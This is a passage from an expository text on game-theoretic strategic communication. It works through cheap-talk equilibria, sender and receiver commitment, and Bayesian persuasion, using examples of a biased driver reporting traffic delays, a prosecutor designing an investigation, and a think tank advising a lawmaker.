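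Akyol and colleagues make the sender the leader because of how communication systems work. Engineers design an encoder, the device or program that turns a source into a signal, from the statistics of the source, then use it repeatedly without redesigning it for each transmission. Akyol and colleagues think the Crawford-Sobel model does not fit such settings. The argument is strong for a device with a fixed encoder that the receiver can study. It applies less well to people, who can also report by habit but can break the habit when doing so benefits them.

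Sayin and colleagues justify the same order by the hierarchy between the players, in which the sender announces her policies beforehand and sticks to them. Sarıtaş and colleagues note that Nash and Stackelberg equilibria both have applications, and that the choice between them depends on whether the sender is in fact committed.

In *Information Extraction from a Strategic Sender*, Vora and Kulkarni (2020) study how much of the truth a receiver can recover from a sender who may lie. They call the receiver the leader because it announces how it will interpret each message, anticipating the sender's reply. They contrast this with information design, where the sender shapes what the receiver learns. In their example with three possible states, a receiver that takes every message literally can be sure of recovering only one state. If it announces that it will interpret the message "1" as "2",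 it can recover two.

This explains why a receiver would want a well-chosen rule, but whether a particular receiver can bind itself to one is a question of fact. Leading is also not clearly better for the receiver. *Information Revelation Through Signalling* (Deori and Kulkarni, 2022) compares the receiver-led game with a similar game in which the sender leads, and shows that the receiver always recovers at least as many states when it follows as when it leads.

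That result depends on the receiver caring only about how many states it recovers correctly. In *Communicating About Endogenous Issues* (2026), where the receiver is limited to simple linear decision rules, the receiver almost always does strictly better by committing, while committing only lets the sender choose among the equilibria that exist without commitment.

If it is unclear who commits first, the analyst can solve the game under each assumption and see how much the answer changes. Le Treust and Tomala (2020), in *Point-to-Point Strategic Communication*, did this for a sender and a receiver connected by a noisy channel. They worked out the set of Nash outcomes and the best attainable outcomes when the sender commits, when the receiver commits, and when the two cooperate fully.

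### From the setting to the model

The table lists the features to look for. Where the sender leads, it assumes that she knows the receiver's goal and prior.

| What the analyst observes | Example | Who leads | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The receiver cannot see or estimate the sender's policy, and has not disclosed a rule | A driver reports to a service that has no other source on delays | Nobody | Nash |
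| The sender fixes a procedure before learning the state, the receiver can inspect it, and the sender must report the result | A prosecutor's investigation | Sender | Sender-led |
| The platform pursues a known goal, checks reports, and updates faster than its informants change their habits | A spam filter that its operator retrains every few hours | Informants, as a group | Sender-led |
| The platform corrects for average behaviour, and each informant acts alone | One driver among 10,000 | Nobody | Nash |
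| The platform publishes a formula but revises it whenever reports shift | "Report minus last month's average padding" | Informants, as a group | Sender-led |
| The platform keeps a known rule for longer than its informants take to adapt | "Estimate equals report" | Platform | Receiver-led |
| The sender has a known policy but can sometimes depart from it or withhold results | A drug company that chooses which trials to submit | Sender, in part | Partial commitment, compared with both Nash and sender-led |

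## Finding the Nash equilibrium of a cheap talk game

When the service cannot see how the driver reports and has announced no rule, both best-response conditions must hold at once. Constant padding never satisfies them, but Crawford and Sobel found which strategies do. In their leading example, the state m is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the costs are again (m − u)² for the receiver and (m + b − u)² for the sender, with b positive.

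The driver's game is the same as this example, but in different units. If time is measured in half-hours, a 30-minute delay is m = 1 and a 3-minute bias is b = 0.1. Multiplying a cost by 900 converts it from squared half-hours to squared minutes.

### Honesty and babbling

Honest reporting fails here as it did for the driver, because the sender does better to report m + b if the receiver believes her. Any other code that gives each state its own message fails too, because she will send the message for m + b.

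This argument needs states that lie close together. Wolitzky gives an example with four states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and a bias of 3/16. The sender lies when the state is 0, because claiming it is 1/4 brings the action within 1/16 of her ideal instead of 3/16. With a bias below 1/8, claiming the next state up would move the action further from her ideal, so she tells the truth. A driver with a 3-minute bias would also be honest if delays came only in steps of 10 minutes.

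The other extreme is the *babbling equilibrium*, in which messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. For example, the driver reports "no delay" whatever she sees, and the service always publishes 15 minutes. Every cheap talk game has a babbling equilibrium. With b = 0.1, the receiver's cost in this equilibrium is 1/12 (0.0833) and the sender's is 0.0933.

### Two messages

Between these extremes, the sender can report whether the state is above or below some boundary t. After "low", the receiver's best action is the midpoint t/2, and after "high" it is (1 + t)/2. These strategies form an equilibrium only if a sender whose state is t is indifferent between the two messages. If she strictly preferred "high", senders with states slightly below t would too, although they are supposed to say "low".

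Her ideal action at the boundary is t + b. With squared costs she is indifferent when this lies halfway between the two actions:

t + b = ½[t/2 + (1 + t)/2], which gives t = ½ − 2b.

For b = 0.1, the boundary is 0.3 and the actions are 0.15 and 0.65. The driver says "light" for delays under 9 minutes and "heavy" for longer ones, and the service publishes 4.5 or 19.5 minutes, respectively.

A driver with an 8-minute delay wants the map to show 11 minutes. If she says "heavy", the map shows 19.5, which is 8.5 minutes too high for her. If she says "light", it shows 4.5, which is 6.5 minutes too low. She therefore says "light", even though she still wants to exaggerate, because "heavy" would exaggerate too much.

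The receiver's expected squared error comes from the lengths of the two intervals. Within an interval of length L the error averages L²/12, and the state falls in that interval with probability L, so each interval contributes L³/12:

(0.3³ + 0.7³)/12 = 0.370/12 = 0.0308.

The sender's cost is always the receiver's cost plus b². The receiver's action u is the average of the state m given the message, so m − u averages to zero, and so does the cross term in the expansion of (m − u + b)².

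| Equilibrium at b = 0.1 | Receiver's cost | Sender's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Babbling | 0.0833 | 0.0933 |
| Two messages, boundary 0.3 | 0.0308 | 0.0408 |

The service's typical error (the square root of its cost) falls from 8.7 minutes to 5.3. The driver's cost falls by the same amount as the service's, and would fall further, to 0.01, if she could commit to revealing everything.

### More than two messages

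With N messages, the sender reports which of N intervals the state lies in. Call the boundaries t₀ = 0, t₁, …, t_N = 1. After message i the receiver chooses the midpoint of the interval from tᵢ₋₁ to tᵢ. The indifference condition at tᵢ is

tᵢ + b = ½[(tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ)/2 + (tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁)/2],

which simplifies to

tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b.

Each interval is longer than the one before it by 4b. Ian Ball explains why without algebra in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 24* (2025). If two neighbouring intervals had the same length, their midpoints would be equally far from the boundary, and a sender at the boundary with an upward bias would choose the upper one. To make her indifferent, the average of the two midpoints has to rise by b. With the lower interval fixed, the upper midpoint has to rise by 2b, so the upper interval has to grow by 4b.

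If the first interval has length d, the lengths are d, d + 4b, d + 8b and so on, and they have to add up to 1:

Nd + 2N(N − 1)b = 1.

Since d must be positive, an equilibrium with N intervals exists exactly when

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

| Number of intervals | Bias must be below | In the driver's game |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 7.5 minutes |
| 3 | 1/12 | 2.5 minutes |
| 4 | 1/24 | 75 seconds |
| 5 | 1/40 | 45 seconds |
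| 10 | 1/180 | 10 seconds |

With b = 0.1, the value of 2bN(N − 1), which must be below 1, is 0.4 for N = 2 and 1.2 for N = 3, so an equilibrium can have at most two intervals. If the bias is at least a quarter of the whole range, the only equilibrium is babbling. Even a driver who wants the estimate to be 10 seconds too high cannot credibly distinguish ten levels of delay.

Solving for d gives the boundaries tᵢ = i/N − 2i(N − i)b. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, derives the same formula with a plus sign before the second term, because the receiver wants the higher action. In that version, the intervals shrink from left to right.

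*Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) works out the case b = 0.05, which allows three intervals. In the driver's game, this is a bias of 1.5 minutes, the boundaries are at 4 and 14 minutes, and the service publishes 2, 9 or 22 minutes. The intervals are 4, 10 and 16 minutes long, each 6 minutes longer than the one before.

Adding up L³/12 over the N intervals gives the receiver's cost in general:

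1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is the cost of N equal intervals, and the second is the cost added by their unequal lengths. Going from N to N + 1 intervals lowers the total whenever 2N(N + 1)b < 1. This is also the condition for an equilibrium with N + 1 intervals to exist, so the receiver is better off with each additional interval that an equilibrium allows. The sender gains equally, because her cost is the receiver's plus the constant b².

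In any equilibrium, the receiver corrects for the sender's strategy, so the average action equals the average state. A biased sender therefore cannot push the action up on average, and she gains from communication only by making the action more accurate.

### Why every equilibrium is coarse

So far we have assumed that the sender uses intervals. Sarıtaş and colleagues prove that she must do so in equilibrium when the state is a single number, whatever its probability distribution. Every Nash equilibrium is then *quantized*, meaning that the receiver takes only actions separated by gaps, each for its own interval of states. Their proof, with the sign convention used for the driver, is as follows.

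Take any two actions u < u′ that the receiver takes in equilibrium. The sender prefers u to u′ when her ideal, m + b, is closer to u, which means when m lies below

m̄ = (u + u′)/2 − b.

So every state that leads to u is at or below m̄, and every state that leads to u′ is at or above it. The receiver's action is the average of the states that lead to it, so u ≤ m̄ ≤ u′. Substituting for m̄ in u ≤ m̄ gives u′ − u ≥ 2b, and substituting in m̄ ≤ u′ gives u′ − u ≥ −2b, so the two actions are at least 2|b| apart. When the state varies continuously, an interval's average lies strictly inside it, so the gap is strictly more than 2|b|.

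If the state is bounded, an equilibrium can have only finitely many actions. When b = 0.1 and the state lies between 0 and 1, the actions must be more than 0.2 apart, so at most five fit. The indifference conditions, which depend on the whole distribution of the state, lower this maximum to two.

In their paper on dynamic games, Sarıtaş and colleagues extend this result to senders who randomize their messages. They also note that the number of intervals can be finite even when the state has no upper limit. For example, it is finite when the state has an exponential distribution, where larger values are steadily rarer, and the sender wants a higher action than the receiver does.

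A quantized equilibrium can preserve all the information. If delays came only in 10-minute steps, the driver with a 3-minute bias could report each delay exactly, because the published estimates would be 10 minutes apart, more than the required 6.

Squared costs are not essential either. Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria take the form of intervals for a broad class of payoffs in which both players want higher actions in higher states and the sender always wants a higher action than the receiver. They also showed that if N intervals are possible, so is every smaller number. The theorem is correct, but their proof contained mistakes, which Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*.

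### When the state has several dimensions

The spacing proof orders all states along a line, so it requires the state to be a single number. Sarıtaş and colleagues give a counterexample in which the state is a pair (m₁, m₂), spread evenly over a square with sides of length 1. The sender's bias is 0.3 on the first coordinate and zero on the second, and both players minimize the sum of the squared errors.

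In one equilibrium, the sender reports m₂ exactly and says nothing about m₁. The receiver chooses 0.5 for the first coordinate and the reported number for the second. The sender has no reason to lie because her report affects only the second coordinate, where she and the receiver want the same thing. The receiver's action on that coordinate varies continuously, with no minimum gap between actions. For example, if the driver reports both the delay and the price of fuel at a roadside station, she can be vague about the delay and exact about the price.

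The example works only if the two coordinates are independent. If high fuel prices tended to go with long delays, a higher reported price would raise the service's estimate of the delay, and the driver would have a reason to inflate the price too.

Having several dimensions to talk about can help even a sender who is biased in every state. Wolitzky presents an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller with two goods wants the buyer to buy one of them and doesn't care which. Each good's value to the buyer, and the buyer's value from buying nothing, are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer would ignore praise for a single good, since the seller would always give it. But the seller can credibly say which good is better, because both answers make a sale equally likely. The buyer then buys with probability two thirds instead of one half, and both gain.

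*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) showed that when there is more than one sender, they can typically reveal a multidimensional state in full, however large the conflict of interest.

### Choosing among equilibria

At b = 0.1 the theory allows both babbling and the two-message equilibrium, and smaller biases allow more equilibria. Some equilibria differ only in what the messages mean. For example, the driver and the service could swap the meanings of "light" and "heavy" without changing any published estimate. Gordon and colleagues distinguish this harmless multiplicity from the kind that matters, where the same delay leads to different estimates in different equilibria.

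Most applications assume the equilibrium with the most intervals, usually called the "most informative" one. The name is slightly misleading, because an equilibrium with fewer intervals can separate delays that this one groups together. With a 1.5-minute bias, the two-message equilibrium has its boundary at 12 minutes, so it separates a delay of 11 minutes from one of 13. The three-message equilibrium is more accurate on average, but it puts both delays in its middle interval.

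Crawford and Sobel choose the most informative equilibrium because both players prefer it before the sender learns the state. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, find this unconvincing, because the sender may prefer a less informative equilibrium once she knows the state. With a bias of 3 minutes, a driver with a 12-minute delay wants the map to show 15. It shows 15 in the babbling equilibrium and 19.5 in the two-message equilibrium. Drivers with delays between 6.75 and 14.25 minutes, a quarter of all cases, prefer the babbling equilibrium.

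The usual ways of eliminating implausible equilibria restrict what the receiver may believe after an unexpected message. They have no effect in cheap talk, where a babbling sender can use every message at random and leave none unexpected. Farrell's 1993 criterion, *neologism-proofness*, rejects an equilibrium if some group of senders could announce "we are in this group" and, if the receiver believed them, exactly the members of the group would gain. In the two-message equilibrium, if a driver announced "my delay is over 19 minutes" and the service believed it, the service would publish 24.5 instead of 19.5. Drivers with delays over 19 minutes would gain and all others would lose, so the criterion rejects this equilibrium. It also rejects babbling, which leaves no equilibrium in this example.

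Chen and colleagues propose a weaker test, *no incentive to separate*, which requires the sender in the lowest state to do at least as well in equilibrium as she would if she could prove her state. A driver with no delay wants the map to show 3 minutes. If she could prove that the road was clear, the map would show 0, which is 3 minutes off. Under babbling it shows 15, which is 12 minutes off, so babbling fails the test. The two-message equilibrium passes because the map shows 4.5, which is only 1.5 minutes off.

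In the uniform example, an equilibrium passes this test when its first interval is no longer than 4b. If the first interval is longer than that, there is room for another one, so only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes. (When the first interval is exactly 4b long, the additional interval would have length zero.)

Small changes to the game give the test some support. Chen and colleagues add either a slight chance that the sender is always honest and the receiver always credulous, or a small cost of lying. As either addition shrinks to zero, the remaining equilibria pass the test, provided that the sender never sends a lower message in a higher state and, with lying costs, that the receiver never responds to a higher message with a lower action. Without such an ordering, the first change can fail to rule out any equilibrium when the game has finitely many states, messages and actions.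 *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* also reaches the most informative equilibrium, by letting the sender waste money as a signal and then shrinking the amount available to zero.

Gordon and colleagues start from an agreed order of messages and study repeated best responses. Suppose drivers with a 3-minute bias always say "heavy". Because of the ordering, "light" could come only from a driver with no delay, so the service publishes 0 after "light" and 15 after "heavy". Drivers with delays under 4.5 minutes then prefer to say "light". The service adjusts its estimates to 2.25 and 17.25, which moves the boundary to 6.75 minutes. Each round halves the boundary's remaining distance to 9. They prove that, with enough messages and under a regularity condition that the uniform example satisfies, this process converges to the most informative equilibrium from any starting point.

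Their argument is persuasive where the words already have an order, as numbers do, and the players have time to adjust. It is weaker for a single exchange between strangers, and a service that has decided to ignore all reports will never begin the process. The sender's best Nash payoff in the uniform example comes from the equilibrium with the most intervals, whether or not players would reach it, so the choice of equilibrium matters less for measuring the value of commitment.

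### Checking a candidate equilibrium

To check a proposed equilibrium, the analyst needs only a few steps:

1. List the intervals and confirm that they cover every state without overlapping.
2. Set the receiver's action after each message to the average state in that interval.
3. At each boundary t, confirm that t + b lies halfway between the actions on either side.
4. Give each unused message the same action as one of the used messages.

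The third step extends the argument from the boundaries to every state. The sender's cost from a lower action u minus her cost from a higher action u′ is (u′ − u)(2m + 2b − u − u′), which rises with m. So if she is indifferent between them at the boundary, she prefers the higher action in every state above it and the lower action in every state below it.

The fourth step gives the sender no reason to try an unused message, as Ball explains in the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture. It works only because sending a message doesn't itself affect payoffs. If an employer treated applicants without a degree as if they had one, nobody would go to college, because a degree is costly.

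The driver's original plan was to report "light" for delays under 10 minutes and "heavy" for longer ones. This fails at the third step because the midpoint of the service's two estimates is 12.5, but a driver at the 10-minute boundary wants an estimate of 13.

The procedure also works for non-uniform priors, with each interval's average in place of its midpoint, though the intervals then need not grow by 4b. Suppose short delays are the most likely, with a probability density that falls linearly to zero at 30 minutes. With the same 3-minute bias, solving the condition in the third step numerically puts the boundary between "light" and "heavy" at about 4.7 minutes, compared with 9 under the uniform prior.

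## Finding the equilibrium when the sender leads

When the sender leads, only the receiver's best-response condition has to hold, so finding the equilibrium is an optimization problem for the sender:

1. Write down the receiver's best response to an arbitrary sender policy.
2. Substitute it into the sender's cost or payoff, which then depends on her policy alone.
3. Find the policy that makes the result best for her.

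The second step usually shows that only one or two features of the policy matter, which simplifies the third step even though a policy can attach any mixture of messages to every state.

### A constant bias

Whatever policy the driver announces, the service responds to a message with the average of the delays that lead to it. Her cost is then the service's squared error plus b², just as in a Nash equilibrium:

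E[(m + b − u)²] = E[(m − u)²] + b².

She cannot change b², so she minimizes the service's error, which she can bring to zero by giving each delay its own message.

This proves the theorem of Sarıtaş and colleagues that a sender who leads reveals everything, for any probability distribution of the state. They say the game becomes a "team" problem, in which both players pursue the same objective.

With b = 0.1, the service's error is 0 and the driver's cost is 0.01. Her lowest cost in a Nash equilibrium was 0.0408, so the value of commitment is 0.0308. With time measured in minutes, her cost falls from 36.75 to 9.

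More generally, the value of commitment here equals the service's error in the most informative Nash equilibrium. When the state is uniform between 0 and 1, this error is 1/12 for any bias b of at least 1/4, and about b/3 when b is small.

### A proportional bias

The argument relies on b being the same in every state. Suppose instead that the sender operates a toll road and wants the published delay to be a fixed fraction a of the true one, so her cost is (am − u)². Because u is the average of m given the message, E[mu] equals E[u²], and her cost becomes

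E[(am − u)²] = a²E[m²] − 2aE[mu] + E[u²] = a²E[m²] + (1 − 2a)E[u²].

Only E[u²] depends on her policy. It is largest when she reveals everything, because the estimates then vary as much as the delays do. It is smallest when she reveals nothing, because the estimate then never changes. If a is above 1/2, the coefficient 1 − 2a is negative, so she reveals everything. If a is below 1/2, the coefficient is positive, so she reveals nothing. If a is exactly 1/2, all policies are equally good for her.

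To see why the threshold is one half, suppose a delay is 10 minutes longer than average. An operator with a = 0.7 wants the estimate to rise by 7 minutes. It rises by 10 if she reveals the delay and doesn't change if she hides it, so revealing gets her closer to what she wants. An operator with a = 0.3 wants a rise of only 3 minutes, so hiding the delay gets her closer. If delays are spread evenly between 0 and 30 minutes, the average squared gap between the estimate and the one the first operator wants is 27 square minutes if she reveals every delay and 57 if she hides them all. For the second operator, it is 147 if she reveals them and 117 if she hides them.

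The Nash equilibria have a different threshold. With two messages and a uniform state between 0 and 1, the boundary t has to satisfy

at = ½[t/2 + (1 + t)/2], which gives t = 1/(4a − 2).

This lies below 1 only if a is above 3/4, and the indifference conditions for three or more messages also require a to be above 3/4. So an operator with a between 1/2 and 3/4 can convey nothing without commitment, but chooses to reveal everything if she can commit. If a is below 1/2, she reveals nothing in either game and gains nothing from commitment.

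Kamenica and Gentzkow found the threshold of one half in a model of lobbying. A lobbyist pays for a study to influence a politician who wants the socially best policy. The lobbyist's ideal policy is a weighted average of the socially best policy, with weight α, and an extreme policy his employers favour. He commissions a fully revealing study if α is above 1/2 and no study if it is below. How extreme the employers' policy is does not affect this choice, because it adds a loss he cannot avoid, like the driver's b².

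This prediction fits poorly with the common observation that industry-funded studies tend to favour the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that the audience may not be fully rational, that lobbyists may be able to distort results afterwards, or that the payoffs may differ from those in the model. The last explanation deserves weight because the all-or-nothing answer depends on squared costs. With another measure of error, such as the absolute difference, the receiver no longer responds with the average, so the calculation changes.

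*Strategic Gaussian Signaling under Linear Sensitivity Mismatch* (Munif, Varma and Lasaulce, 2026) makes that point about squared costs and derives the same threshold for a state with a Gaussian (bell curve) distribution and a sender who has both a proportional and a constant bias. When the state is a single number, the proof does not need the Gaussian assumption. The assumption matters more when the state has several coordinates. The sender's ideal action is then Am, where A is a matrix. To find her policy, one computes I − (A + Aᵀ), rescales it by the covariance of the state, and finds the eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues. She reveals the combinations of coordinates given by these eigenvectors and hides the rest.

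If the coordinates are independent and A is diagonal, this rule applies the threshold of one half to each coordinate separately. An operator who wants the service to respond to 70% of the delay and 30% of the accident count will disclose the delay and withhold the accident count.

A bias that only the sender knows also leads to partial disclosure. Akyol and colleagues study a sender whose ideal action is m + θ, where θ is her private bias and both numbers are Gaussian. They prove that her best policy is essentially unique, and that she sends a weighted sum of the two numbers. Suppose m and θ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. If she sends m + kθ, the receiver's estimate is (m + kθ)/(1 + k²) and her cost is

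2 − (1 + 2k)/(1 + k²),

which is lowest at k ≈ 0.62. Her cost is then 0.38, compared with 1 if she reveals m alone. The receiver's error is 0.28, compared with 0 if she reveals m and 1 if she sends nothing. The receiver cannot subtract θ as the service subtracted the driver's 3 minutes, because he does not know how large it is. The sender therefore gets part of her bias into the estimate.

### The prosecutor

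When the receiver chooses among a few separate actions, a small change in belief usually doesn't affect the choice, but at certain points it does. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor exploits this. He and the judge both initially believe that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge wants the correct verdict, and the prosecutor wants a conviction regardless of guilt. The prosecutor commits to an investigation and must report its result.

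The judge's *posterior* is the probability of guilt she assigns after hearing the result. Her best response is to convict if it is at least 0.5. If the prosecutor gets 1 from a conviction and 0 from an acquittal, his expected payoff is the probability that the investigation produces a posterior of at least 0.5.

The judge's posterior beliefs, weighted by how often each occurs, must average to her prior of 0.3, so if some results make her more confident of guilt, others must make her less confident. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a distribution of posteriors that meets this condition *Bayes plausible*. They prove that for every Bayes-plausible distribution, some investigation produces it, so the prosecutor can choose the distribution first and then work out the tests and witnesses.

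Suppose the judge convicts with probability p. Her posterior is at least 0.5 when she convicts and at least 0 otherwise, so its average is at least 0.5p. The average is 0.3, so p can be at most 0.6. The prosecutor reaches this limit if the judge's posterior is exactly 0.5 when she convicts and 0 when she acquits.

Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The investigation has to return "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones, chosen at random. Half of the 60 defendants with a "guilty" result are then guilty, so the judge is willing to convict them. The other 40 are certainly innocent, so she acquits them.

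The judge gains nothing from this investigation. Without it, she would acquit everyone and be right in 70 of 100 cases. With it, she correctly convicts 30 defendants and correctly acquits 40, so she is again right in 70 cases. A fully revealing investigation would make her right every time, but only 30 defendants would be convicted.

The prosecutor gains less when the judge demands more certainty. If she convicted only when the probability of guilt was at least 0.9, then by the same argument he could win convictions in at most 0.3/0.9, or one third, of cases, only slightly more than the 30% he would get by being honest.

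If the prosecutor cannot commit, he learns whether the defendant is guilty and then tells the judge whatever he likes. Guilty or not, he will choose a message with the highest chance of conviction, so every message he uses must have the same chance. If that chance were above zero, the judge's posterior probability of guilt would be at least 0.5 after every message, and the posteriors could not average to the prior of 0.3. She therefore always acquits, he gets 0, and the value of commitment is 0.6.

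### Solving the game on a graph

Bayes plausibility also lets us solve such games with a graph. The horizontal axis shows the judge's posterior q, and the vertical axis shows the prosecutor's payoff v(q). The graph is flat at 0 until q = 0.5, where it jumps to 1. An investigation with two possible results gives two points on this graph, and the prosecutor's expected payoff is the height of the line between them at the prior.

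His best payoff is therefore the height at the prior of the *concave envelope* of v, the lowest concave function that lies on or above the graph. Finding this envelope is called *concavification*. In the prosecutor's case, the envelope rises in a straight line from 0 at q = 0 to 1 at q = 0.5, and stays at 1 after that. At the prior of 0.3, its height is 0.6. If the prior were 0.5 or more, the judge would convict anyway, so the envelope and the graph would coincide there and the prosecutor would have nothing to gain.

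The points where the line touches the graph give the posteriors, and Bayes' rule then gives the policy. An innocent defendant gets a "guilty" result with probability 0.5 × 0.6/0.7, or 3/7, which is the 30 out of 70 found above.

If v is concave, no line between two of its points rises above it, so the sender does best by revealing nothing. If v is convex, she does best by revealing everything. The toll-road operator's payoff from an estimate u is (2a − 1)u², apart from terms she cannot influence. This is convex when a is above 1/2 and concave when a is below 1/2. The driver with a constant bias corresponds to a = 1.

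When the graph is hard to draw, two features of the prosecutor's solution help in checking a proposed policy. First, the judge acquits, which is the action the prosecutor likes least, only when she is certain that the defendant is innocent. If she acquitted with some doubt left, the prosecutor could move a few guilty defendants into the "guilty" group and gain convictions. Second, when she convicts, she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, because any certainty beyond what she needs to convict would be wasted. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the first feature holds for any action that is the sender's worst in every state, and that the second holds much more widely, apart from exceptional payoffs.

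### The graph without commitment

Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, found a corresponding method for Nash equilibrium. It applies when the sender cares only about the action, not the state, as with the prosecutor or a salesperson on commission. Without commitment, every message she uses must give her the same payoff, or she would stop using the worse ones. She can therefore join two points on the graph only if they are at the same height.

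They prove that her best cheap-talk payoff is the height, at the prior, of the *quasiconcave envelope* of v. With two states, this is the lowest function on or above the graph that never falls and then rises again. One draws it by filling each valley in the graph up to the lower of its two edges. The prosecutor's graph never falls, so it has no valleys, and his cheap-talk payoff at 0.3 is 0. The value of commitment is the gap, at the prior, between the concave and quasiconcave envelopes.

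In their example of a graph with a valley, a think tank advises a lawmaker. One of two reforms is good and the other is bad, with equal odds either way. The lawmaker passes a reform if he is more than 75% sure it is good, is indifferent at exactly 75%, and otherwise keeps the status quo. The think tank gets 2 if he passes reform 2, 1 if he passes reform 1, and 0 if he keeps the status quo.

Let q be the probability that reform 2 is the good one. The think tank's payoff is 1 when q is at most 1/4, 0 when q is between 1/4 and 3/4, and 2 when q is at least 3/4. At the prior, q = 1/2, the payoff is 0. The quasiconcave envelope equals 1 there, so cheap talk gives the think tank a payoff of 1. The concave envelope joins the payoff of 1 at q = 0 to the payoff of 2 at q = 3/4, and it equals 5/3 at the prior. Commitment therefore raises the think tank's payoff by 2/3 over cheap talk.

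The think tank can use the same messaging strategy in both games. It always recommends reform 2 when that reform is good, and also recommends it one time in three when reform 1 is good. After hearing "reform 2", the lawmaker is 75% sure that reform 2 is good. If the think tank has committed to this strategy, he can pass reform 2 whenever it is recommended. If it has not committed and he did the same, it would recommend reform 2 every time, and the recommendation would carry no information. In the Nash equilibrium he passes reform 2 only half the time he hears it recommended, so that both recommendations are worth 1 to the think tank.

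The lawmaker is indifferent when he hears "reform 2", so he does equally well in both games, and the think tank's loss in the Nash equilibrium benefits nobody. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) shows that such waste is typical. For all but exceptional payoffs, any cheap-talk outcome that involves randomization is inefficient, meaning that another outcome would make one player better off without hurting the other.

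Lipnowski and Ravid also prove that, for almost every prior, a sender who does not care about the state either gets her best possible payoff through cheap talk or strictly gains from commitment. The result requires finitely many states and actions. It does not cover the driver or the toll-road operator, who both care about the state.

### When the best policy has to randomize

The prosecutor's investigation randomizes, so identical innocent defendants can get different results. If he could commit only to investigations that give each type of defendant a fixed result, he would choose the fully revealing one and win 30% of cases. In *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, Kamenica and Lin (2024) prove that, with finitely many states and actions and for all but exceptional payoffs, commitment is valuable exactly when the sender does strictly better by randomizing.

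One half of the proof starts with a best policy for the leader that assigns a single message to each state. For all but exceptional payoffs, the receiver strictly prefers his response to each message, so a small change in the policy does not alter it. If, in some state, the leader preferred the response to a different message, she could gain by sending that message there with a small probability. Her policy is already the best available, so she must be willing to send the assigned message in every state. The policy is therefore part of a Nash equilibrium, and she does not need to commit to it.

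Kamenica and Lin apply the theorem to a school that grades its students. They call grading fair if students who are alike in every relevant respect get the same grade. If a fair policy is best for the school, its teachers' discretionary grades would work equally well, so the school gains from committing to a grading policy only if it prefers to grade unfairly.

The theorem also makes it easier to check whether commitment matters. Linear programming can find the leader's best policy, while even approximating the best cheap-talk payoff is computationally intractable in general. An analyst can therefore solve the linear program and check whether one of the best policies involves no randomization. Kamenica and Lin calculate that, with two actions and many states, commitment has no value for about a quarter of all possible payoffs. With three actions, the share falls to 1 in 27.

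The theorem covers only finite games, so it does not apply to the driver, whose delay and the service's estimate both vary continuously. Her best policy as leader involves no chance, yet she still benefits from commitment. The proof requires a receiver who does not react to small changes in the policy, but the service reacts to every one. If delays come in 10-minute steps, a driver with a 3-minute bias is honest even without committing, so leading gains her nothing.

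Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel (2026), in *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation*, work out when randomization is necessary for a receiver who wants to name the state correctly, as the judge does. With two states, the answer depends on what the sender gains from each kind of mistake. In the courtroom, where innocence is the likelier state, the rule is as follows, leaving aside exact ties:

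- If the sender gains from neither kind of mistake, she reveals everything.
- If she gains from the acquittal of a guilty defendant, and gains at least as much from it as from the conviction of an innocent one, she reveals nothing.
- Otherwise, she randomizes.

The prosecutor gains 1 from convicting an innocent defendant and loses 1 from acquitting a guilty one, so he randomizes.

In this model, a sender facing more than two states needs to consider only a finite list of posteriors, those that spread the probability evenly over some group of states, including groups of one. Three states give seven such posteriors. The courtroom example has two states, which give three: certain innocence, certain guilt and even odds. Only two pairs of these can average to the prior probability of guilt, 0.3. Pairing certain innocence with certain guilt gives a conviction rate of 30%, and pairing certain innocence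 with even odds gives 60%.

Kazıklı and colleagues describe a randomized policy as "misinformation", which overstates the deception in the model. A judge who hears "guilty" knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and correctly concludes that the defendant is as likely to be innocent as guilty.

They also show that, with this kind of receiver, the leader reveals either everything or nothing if her payoff changes continuously with the receiver's belief. Her interests must then be either essentially the same as the receiver's or directly opposed to them. The toll-road operator faced the same all-or-nothing choice, but because of squared costs.

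### Leadership that hurts the receiver

A receiver who knows the sender's policy can always ignore her messages, so he never does worse than he would with no information. But he can do worse than in a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose an adviser knows which of two equally likely states, A or B, has occurred. Her client can take a safe action or bet on one of the states. He gets 0.75 from the safe action, 1 from a correct bet and 0 from a wrong bet. The adviser gets 1 if he takes the safe action, 0.1 if he bets correctly and 0 if he bets wrongly. He bets only if he is at least 75% sure of the state.

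In one Nash equilibrium, the adviser names the true state and the client bets on it, so she gets 0.1 and he gets 1. He treats any other message, including silence, as "A". She would like him to play safe, but no message would make him do so, and she would lose the 0.1 by lying.

If the adviser leads, she announces that she will reveal nothing. The client can then infer nothing from her silence, so he chooses the safe option. She gets 1, the most she can get, and he gets 0.75, a quarter less than he would get if she did not lead.

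One could object that this comparison starts from the wrong Nash equilibrium. Babbling is also an equilibrium, and it gives the sender 1 and the receiver 0.75 without any commitment. Commitment therefore adds nothing to the sender's best Nash payoff, and leading only guarantees her the equilibrium she prefers.

But a sender who leads can also hurt the receiver when both players prefer the informative equilibrium to babbling. If the adviser's payoffs are instead 0.6 when the client plays safe, 1 when he correctly bets on A, 0.3 when he correctly bets on B, and 0 when he bets wrongly, naming the true state is still a Nash equilibrium. It now gives her 0.65 on average, more than babbling (0.6) or any other Nash equilibrium.

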